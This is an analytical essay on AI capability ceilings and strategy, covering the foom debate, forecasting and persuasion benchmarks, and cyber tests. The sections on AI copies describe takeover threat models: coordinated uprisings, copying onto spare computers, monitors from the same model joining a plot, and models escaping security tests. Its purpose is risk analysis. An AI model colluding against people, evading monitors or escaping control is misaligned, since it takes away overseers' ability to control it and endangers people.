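Whether greater ability brings power also depends on which abilities improve together. An AI might become much better at programming, and so at improving itself, without becoming better at diplomacy or war. Such skills tend to go together in people, but Chalmers notes that they don't have to in machines. He adds, however, that a brilliant programmer with no gift for diplomacy might still build a system that is good at it. This seems plausible where the programmer can test the result, but it is hard to tell whether a system is good at diplomacy without letting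 it negotiate.

Extra intelligence may advance science less than one would hope. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, since scientists cannot keep up with most of what others discover. A graphene researcher thought that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, needed little more than a sample and a few wires, but within years a publishable experiment required stacking several almost flawless layers. If poor organisation is the main problem, AIs that share everything they learn could speed science up enormously, but if the remaining problems are just harder, even a much better mind would face steeply diminishing returns.

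### Alignment first, or a halt

If AI can become far more capable than people, its overseers may not be able to correct it once it has bad goals. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that control is useful, but thinks it is mainly useful while AI is close to human level, when it can give researchers time to work on alignment. It compares relying on control alone after that to relying on ordinary computer security against a national intelligence agency. Chalmers says each generation of AI may pass its values on to the next, which makes the values of the early systems especially important.

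MIRI doubts that there will be enough time, because it expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence. Developers now make models behave acceptably through repeated trial and correction, but they might get no chance to correct a serious mistake with a superintelligence. MIRI therefore wants governments to halt development, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response soon. Besides a high ceiling on intelligence, that estimate assumes that developers will build dangerously capable AI before they know how to give it the right goals, and that an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in acting on them.

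A halt would also require governments to want one. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation, including deliberate prevention, was most likely to stop an intelligence explosion. But when he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not prevent one, because a foreign power might then build the technology first. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor agrees with MIRI that the human level is not a ceiling, but considers a halt expensive and risky and puts most hope in strategies that don't need one. The blogger and MIRI disagree most about how hard alignment is.

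## The case that AI becomes dangerous below any ceiling

MIRI wants to halt AI development largely because it expects AI to become far more capable than people, while Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures largely because they think people using AI can keep up. On a third view, how high the ceiling is matters less than either side thinks. AI that only matched skilled people could still cause a catastrophe because computers could run enormous numbers of copies, people might come to depend on them too heavily, or some people would use them to do harm.

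### Hundreds of millions of workers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the classic argument that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent in his Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He accepts that a superintelligence might win by inventing weapons or plans that no person could think of, but he doesn't think the danger depends on this. He imagines AI systems that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, and no more. If such systems worked together to overthrow humanity, the outcome would depend on how many of them there were and what resources they had.

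His estimate of their number relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore pay for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

which is about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, and if the training run also lasted a year, the same machines could run them all at once. They would outnumber the US armed forces by more than 100 to one and equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Their earnings could then pay for more hardware, and some of them could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

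Both assumptions are rough. Karnofsky adapted them from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computing that AI would need partly by comparison with the brain. His figure for the computing needed to run an AI is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, and changing only that figure to match the report would cut the total to about 30 million. Karnofsky says that using all the central estimates would raise the total, because they imply a larger training run.

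Newer estimates start from real hardware. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) estimated about 7 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000, so the result depends heavily on the method. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* estimated that the world's supply of these chips could simultaneously run between 33 million and 171 million agents using the best models, or billions using efficient open models. A population approaching the size Karnofsky imagined may therefore be possible soon, although the chips would belong to many rival owners and the agents can't yet do everything a human worker can.

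### What a population of copies could do

Speed increases the effective size of this population. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million AIs at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power. Together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. The forecast concerns superintelligent AIs, but the same multiplication applies to AIs of human ability. Speed also helps with long chains of reasoning that can't be split among many workers because each step depends on the last.

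A ceiling at the human level is less reassuring than it sounds because AI can be copied. Very few people are as good as the best expert in a field, and each new expert takes decades to raise and train. If AI could match that expert but never do better, every copy could still be that good.

The copies would also have to work together. Karnofsky thinks this would be easy, since they could email one another. He compares them to a population shortly before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks on the government until it sees a real chance of winning. People might notice a few incidents beforehand and still fail to stop the uprising. However, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it. He addresses whether they could succeed, and discusses why they would try in other posts.

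Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects companies to willingly give them a lot of control because it is profitable. AIs might help run businesses, fleets of cars and perhaps military drones long before anyone suspected them. They could also persuade or pay human allies to rent servers for them. Running only a few AIs would not remove the risk, since most of the world's computers would then be free for an escaped AI to copy itself onto. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

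AI models have already escaped in a limited sense. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, models from four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into real systems while undergoing security tests. Getting out of a test still falls far short of securing property and servers that nobody can shut down.

### Cheaper AI without better AI

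Even if AI stopped improving, the number of copies would keep growing because each would cost less to run. Genewein and colleagues expect the mental work that today's AI can do to become a cheap, standardized commodity, much as physical goods did during industrialization. They call this cognitive industrialization. They estimate that better hardware and algorithms, without any rise in spending, cut the cost of running a fixed job at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

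They imagine a world in which almost anyone could spend a few dollars to repeat the best AI work of 2026, such as the proof about fluid flow or the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Prices have been falling even faster than their estimate. Epoch AI finds that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, a rate that would produce a millionfold drop in about five and a half years. Some of this fall comes from competition between sellers, though, which can't push prices far below costs for long.

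The fourfold trend may also end early. Even if it lasted five years, costs would fall about a thousandfold, still putting today's most expensive AI work within reach of many more people. Genewein and colleagues also warn that much useful work may require newer models that need more computing. This is especially likely in a contest such as cyber-defence, where an old model may be useless against a new one. If the frontier stalled, neither side would have a newer model, and the contest would depend more on how much computing each could afford and how well each used it.

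### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control to AI systems that never attack anyone. Kulveit and colleagues named this danger in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a sequence in which institutions transfer important decisions to AI, people lose real influence over those decisions, and then they lose any realistic way of getting it back. People may end up alive and even prosperous, but unable to change the direction of their civilisation.

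The operator of a power grid might let an AI balance supply and demand because it costs less than the engineers who do the job now. Over the years the engineers retire, and the operator redesigns the control room around the AI. Managers can still legally switch it off, but doing so would cause a blackout. The AI in this example never has to be better than the engineers. If the same thing happened in banks, courts, ministries and armies, overruling the AI systems might do more damage than governments could accept.

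Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. Neither quantity has an agreed measure. But if people lose skills, the gap can widen even when AI stops improving, so a ceiling on AI would not be enough to prevent this.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust AI with small decisions before large ones. Starting small should catch many faulty systems, but it offers less protection here, because the systems work well and each transfer of decisions looks sensible. However, as Sienicki and Sienicki stress, delegation by itself isn't disempowerment. Societies already depend on machines they couldn't switch off without disaster, including the electricity grid, but they can still replace those machines and change who runs them. The hardest part of the argument is showing why people would lose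 that ability everywhere and for good.

### Misuse by people

Misuse requires less of AI than a takeover does, because a person supplies the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will probably not change what hostile actors want, but will let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. In September 2026, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that by late November the centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Cheap open models had helped to make these attacks possible. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, but AI let them search faster and more thoroughly than people could.

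These abilities spread quickly. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute cautioned that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made later.

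Closed models have since advanced further. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, although the institute had not deliberately left a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

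The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. But Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

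The risk of misuse may depend as much on an AI's price as on its skill. Few criminals could hire a team of experts for $168 to work on a network for 15 hours. If that cost fell fourfold a year, the same work would cost about 16 cents in five years, even if models got no better at it.

### Why a low ceiling would still help

People know how to fight an opponent of roughly human ability. The National Cyber Security Centre says the recent attacks are easy to detect and that good security practice would nearly always prevent them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Defenders can use AI too. Martin reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. David Chismon, an official at the centre, still expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.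 The defenders' disadvantage could shrink as those defences improve.

In a conflict with Karnofsky's AIs, people would also start out controlling the power stations, chip factories and armies, unless they had already handed these over. And a large conspiracy is hard to hide. If a plot needs 1,000 copies and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of giving it away, the chance that none of them does is less than 1 per cent. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so if one knows how to avoid detection, the others probably do too. A monitor built from the same model might also join the plot.

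Using different AIs to watch one another would reduce this problem. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or governments doesn't help if their AIs side with each other against people. He is right, but AIs with different goals would have reasons to distrust one another. An AI of human ability couldn't be sure that its allies would keep their promises after a victory, and people could reward it for exposing them. A superintelligence might not need allies, and might find a way past defences that would stop any human attacker. A low ceiling therefore makes a takeover less likely to succeed, although nobody knows by how much.

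Karnofsky's argument also depends on AI being able to plan and do research about as well as people. If the ceiling were below that, a takeover of the kind he describes would be much less plausible. People could still misuse AI or come to rely on it too heavily, since both require only that it be cheap and good enough to use.

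## Why people who agree on the physics disagree on strategy

Almost everyone in the dispute over AI accepts that physics limits what computers can do, and that today's machines are far below those limits. Yet their recommendations range from ordinary product regulation to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Several further claims lie between the physical limits and any policy, and most of the disagreement is about those. The argument for drastic action runs:

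1. Physical limits on intelligence are far above present machines.
2. Methods that people or AIs can discover will get close to those limits.
3. The extra capability matters for the tasks that confer power.
4. It arrives faster than institutions can adapt.
5. Defence does not keep up with offence.
6. The AI systems' aims may diverge from ours.
7. Therefore we should adopt strategy S, such as a halt to AI development.

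An AI wouldn't have to come close to the physical limits to far exceed human ability. If physics allowed a million times human ability, a method that reached only a thousandth of that limit would still produce an AI a thousand times as able as a person. But a high physical limit doesn't show that anyone will find such a method.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued about much of this chain in 2008 blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, with almost unprecedented impact and risk. They disagreed most about "foom", a sudden jump in which a single AI goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of a foom without warning below 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

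Yudkowsky based his argument on how earlier progress had worked. Evolution shaped brains, and brains invented science, but scientists could not rewrite their own brains to get better at science. An AI that understood its own design could improve itself, and each improvement would help it find the next. He saw no sign of diminishing returns up to the human level, since a human brain is vastly more powerful than a chimpanzee's but has only about four times the volume. He also expected differently built AIs to have trouble exchanging what they had learned, so the gains would stay with the AI that made them. He thought a week might be long enough for such a takeoff, because an ordinary processor can carry out about 10^15 sequential steps in that time. But he said a takeoff lasting two years would support the same conclusions.

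Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results to itself until it can take over the world. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computer tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically more productive than others. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, as well as a few big ideas.

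Hanson made the same point about AI by separating a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, and developers share standards, the whole industry can grow quickly without one project leaving the rest behind. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson guessed that taking over the world would require more than twenty orders of magnitude of improvement, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that some of this growth would take years and happen before the critical point. He expected two to six orders of magnitude between that point and nanotechnology, and further growth afterwards, though nobody had measured any of these quantities.

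Another disagreement is about how hard it would be to approach the limit, however high it is. Yudkowsky argued that human thinking has so many visible flaws that correcting them would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can notice a flaw without knowing how to build something better, just as he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. He accepted that evolution had left room for better designs, but wanted evidence that anyone could find many of them quickly.

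Hanson was predicting rapid change. In a later restatement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries, after which the world economy may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less about how capable machines will eventually become than about who will control the growth along the way.

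This led them to different strategies. If one AI could outgrow everyone else in weeks, laws and competitors could not restrain it, so Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work out how to give an AI good values that it would keep as it redesigned itself. Hanson expected many AIs and owners to keep one another in check. He suggested requiring developers to show they could pay for any harm their AIs did, perhaps through insurance. He also suggested that developers who feared losing the race could buy shares in one another.

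Yudkowsky pointed out that even if no AI outgrew the others, together they might outgrow people. They could then agree to exclude slow, unproductive humans from the legal system. Hanson thought this would be hard without damaging the institutions that kept peace among the AIs. But many human societies have protected their own members' property while seizing land from outsiders. The institutions Hanson described would reliably protect humans only if the AIs found it hard to exclude them while still protecting one another.

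### What later events bear on

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate's predictions, gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising, and right that AI would probably come before emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains. But he underrated the importance of computing power, estimating that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's. Since 2012, progress has depended on far larger machines. The total stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. It would be hard for a project that needs this much hardware to grow unnoticed in a basement.

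Hanson also correctly expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread. Most developers now use similar neural networks, and one team's training advances often help others. The evidence on how much AI depends on accumulated human knowledge is more mixed. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky later said that these models generalise more widely than Hanson's view allowed, although the review found no clear prediction of this in the debate.

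These results mostly concern AI that people built, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI builds AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that AI can already automate a major part of AI research and development. He cites the evaluator METR, which found that models in 2022 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. By 2026, that task length had risen to about 12 hours. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) describes several American laboratories automating their research at the same time, and forecasts that each will have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of staff within a year or two.

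Several laboratories have advanced together, which fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But a laboratory that kept its best models for its own research would closely resemble UberTool, and its rivals could not copy improvements they never saw. Steven Byrnes still expects a sudden local jump from a new kind of AI. In *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* (2025), he says most safety researchers now consider that scenario somewhere between extremely unlikely and already disproved. The last fifteen years justify lowering the probability of such a jump, but a method that needed much less computing than today's would restore some of the reasons to take it seriously.

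### Where other people leave the chain

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that methods within reach will lead to superintelligence, and argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce it across all domains. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, an AI that improved its successors' scores on coding tests might make them little better at diplomacy.

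Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute the physics or that capability is rising. They first disagree at the third step of the chain, because they see little headroom in forecasting and persuasion and expect people to limit the power they give AI. They also expect institutions to have time to adapt. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses first. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero.

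The AI Futures Project accepts the whole chain, and expects AI to start improving itself in a sustained loop between 2027 and 2035. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to install a complicated prediction tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. These figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, because many people can use a tool while each spends little time on it. Although the working hours people spend using AI are a good measure of its effect on the economy, they are a poor guide to the danger from a laboratory that automates its own research, since only that laboratory has to adopt the AI.

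In *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and our economic future"), the economist Charles Jones (2026) gives another reason to expect more time. He compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links are the tasks that people still have to do. Even if AI made every other task a thousand times faster, output could still rise slowly until someone automated those tasks too. Jones expects this to delay rapid growth, perhaps for decades, but not to prevent it. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and he thinks the rate could eventually exceed 5 per cent.

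Karnofsky's argument relies on fewer steps than any of the others, because hundreds of millions of AIs of ordinary human ability could be dangerous without getting near a physical limit.

Even people who accept every factual step may not agree on S. The Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes a debate between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Mark Miller, who started from similar premises and reached opposite strategies. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that bans anyone from building superintelligence. Miller most fears a singleton, a single superintelligence with no rivals, and he thinks a pause would make one more likely. His objection is to the treaty's effects, so better evidence about the ceiling would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff between spreading control over AI and concentrating it also makes compromise unlikely to work.

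### Multiplying the steps

Modest differences at each step can produce opposite policies. Suppose two people both take the distant physical limits as settled. They then give each of the next five claims, from reachable methods to diverging aims, a probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. If the first person gives each claim 90 per cent, the chance that all five hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

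If the second person gives each claim a 60 per cent chance, the probability of disaster is about 8 per cent. That person thinks every claim is more likely than not, given the ones before it, but still considers the disaster unlikely.

Suppose a halt would certainly prevent the disaster, but would cause a fifth as much loss as the disaster. On a simple comparison of expected losses, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent, so the first person should support it and the second should oppose it.

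Someone who gives four claims 90 per cent and the fifth 10 per cent reaches a similar total, about 0.07. They should want to investigate the doubtful claim before almost anything else, because confirming it would raise the total to 0.66. The person who gives every claim 60 per cent has no equally obvious claim to investigate first.

Multiplying in this way understates the risk if there are several routes to harm. Misuse, for example, doesn't require the AI's aims to diverge from ours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover separately from highly destructive technologies, concentration of power and the locking in of particular values. The economist Roger Myerson warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions.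 This could happen even if the machines were perfectly obedient.

Yudkowsky made a related argument that self-improvement, steep returns to better mind design and a sudden increase in hardware could each cause a fast takeoff without the others. He quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers avoid offering a jury several motives for a murder, even though it is more likely that one of them is true than that all of them are.

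If the second person saw three independent routes to disaster, each with a probability of 8 per cent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 22 per cent, just enough to justify the halt. But the routes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all three depend on the same claims about reachable methods, useful capability and speed, and differ only in the last two steps. The probability that the shared claims all hold is 0.6³, or about 0.22. If they do, each route has a 36 per cent chance of leading to disaster, and there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one will. The overall chance of disaster is then about 16 per cent, twice that of a single route but still too low to justify the halt.

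### Disagreements that are not about facts

The 20 per cent threshold came from an assumption about how bad the disaster would be compared with the halt. If the disaster were a hundred times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, and both people should support the halt. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to warrant urgent research and precautions. It does not specify what form the precautions should take, so someone could accept its argument and still reject a halt as too harmful. People also differ in how large a certain loss they will accept to avoid a small chance of a much larger one, so they can choose differently even when they agree on every probability.

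Delaying AI also has downsides. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says it would be "hubris or insanity" to think that building powerful AI is without risk, but also calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance. How much a delay matters depends partly on whose lives one counts. Suppose a ten-year halt would prevent AI from saving ten million lives a year, but would reduce the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The halt would lead to 100 million deaths that AI would have prevented, and save an expected 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. Someone who counts only people alive today should oppose the halt, while someone who gives even modest weight to future generations should probably support it.

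Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would make the future good. Hanson expected values to keep changing as they have in the past. He imagined emulated people who were only mildly upset at dying because recent copies of them lived on, and this didn't seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky asked what in such a future would still be good if almost nobody valued it. If the answer was nothing, he wrote, we should be "willing to take almost any risk to prevent its realization".

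## Whether human experts are already near the limit

Much of the disagreement over strategy comes from different beliefs about how much better than human experts AI can get. Experiments can test some of these beliefs directly by giving people and AI the same task. Narayanan and Kapoor made this easier by naming two tasks, forecasting and persuasion, at which they don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people.

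If skilled people are near the limit, AI should catch up with the best of them and then level off, but if the limit is far above them, it should keep improving. In either case AI should be about equal to the best people for a period, so we can't tell from a tie which view is right.

### Forecasting

Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has compared teams of people with teams of AI systems, or bots. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten best bots.

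The Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, is hard to use for this because it depends on how difficult the questions are. Anyone can get a nearly perfect score by predicting that the sun will rise. Metaculus therefore uses peer scores, which compare forecasters on the same question. On a yes-or-no question, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster's peer score is 100 times the average difference between their logarithm and everyone else's. With only two teams, this becomes a head-to-head score:

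score = 100 × ln(a / b),

where a is the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and b is the probability the professionals gave. If the bots said 60 per cent and the professionals said 70, the bots score about −15. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
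| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found no sign that the bots were catching up with the professional forecasters. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 for the bots would mean that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did. Less than a year later, the gap had almost gone. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

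Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. In spring 2026 a bot came third, behind two people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published that July, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer contest. In September AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). But the Cup has only about fifty questions and many entrants, so the winner needs luck as well as skill. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

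Even the team comparison has too few questions to detect the kind of advantage a low ceiling would allow. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect reasoner would outscore a forecaster who says 60 per cent by only about 2.2 points on average. In spring 2026, the teams shared 99 questions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation, Metaculus would need about 550 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2.2-point lead.

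ForecastBench, a benchmark with far more questions, also points to a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time. The institute considers these questions a better test of judgment than the rest of the benchmark, which mostly rewards looking up data.

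However, the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in July 2024, so the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of the newer questions that AI systems answer. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, though the sample is small.

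Another problem with the market questions is that forecasters can see a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how much this helps, using an index on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored about 71 by submitting the price itself. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat it, and neither lead remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A bot that mostly copies the market will level off near the market's accuracy, wherever the true limit is.

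None of these contests measures irreducible error, and it is hard to see how any could. An election happens only once, so nobody can observe whether one candidate's chance was 60 or 70 per cent. Meteorologists can estimate how far ahead the weather is predictable by starting a good model from two almost identical states and seeing how quickly the results diverge, but nobody has a comparable model of politics.

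Forecasting records can at least show that some error was reducible. On ForecastBench, ten days of news and trading reduced the market price's Brier score by 9 per cent, from 0.0843 to 0.0767 on the day forecasts were due. Combining forecasts can also reveal reducible error. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so other bots' forecasts contained information that the best bot's lacked.

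Metaculus could apply the same test to its professionals by averaging their forecasts with the bots'. If the average beat both teams, neither would be at the limit. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence for a ceiling, because both teams might be reading the same news. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI for research.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held up so far. AI has matched teams of experts without clearly beating them, though only some of the questions concern geopolitics. But the bots closed most of a 20-point gap in under a year and only recently reached the human level. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, doesn't think they are close to their ceiling, partly because some of their faults look easy to fix, such as being unable to read some web pages that people can.

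### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act against their own self-interest. Most experiments measure whether a conversation changes people's stated beliefs, which is easier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models differed in scale by a factor of more than 10,000. Training and prompting a model to be persuasive increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did, so greater scale alone may not bring superhuman persuasion.

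In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI systems against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and preparing for about eight hours. The AI systems shifted them by about 13 points.

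The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in these comparisons had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speeds and lengths, it did no better than the coached debaters. Speed is still a real advantage, since nobody outside an experiment has to slow an AI down. But that advantage may not grow much, because a reply of 294 words already takes more than a minute to read. A better model will probably need better arguments to be much more persuasive.

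In the last of these experiments, people gave up real money, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a UK fundraising firm held 1,020 conversations. This is the closest test so far of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, and the result goes against it. However, as in the earlier evaluation with the £20 bonus, giving to charity is only weakly against a person's self-interest.

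*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports another two experiments, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also donated an average of eight pence more from a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

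The effects on attitudes and actions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Using many facts was among the best ways to change minds, but the least effective of eight ways to get petition signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and signing a petition they agree with is hardly against their interests. The debaters' defeat is therefore good evidence that AI can beat experts at changing stated opinions, but poor evidence about whether AI could persuade someone to do something harmful.

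In text conversations about politics, the limit on persuasion is clearly above what trained people achieve. The narrower prediction remains open because researchers can't ethically test it by trying to persuade participants to ruin themselves.

### Mathematics

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far exceed people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, though they didn't predict a limit for mathematics specifically. In June 2026, mathematics didn't yet look like one of those tasks. The best AI scored 6 out of 10 on a set of problems it hadn't seen before, and *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that AI still fell short of top mathematicians.

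Four months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. For 42 per cent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level.

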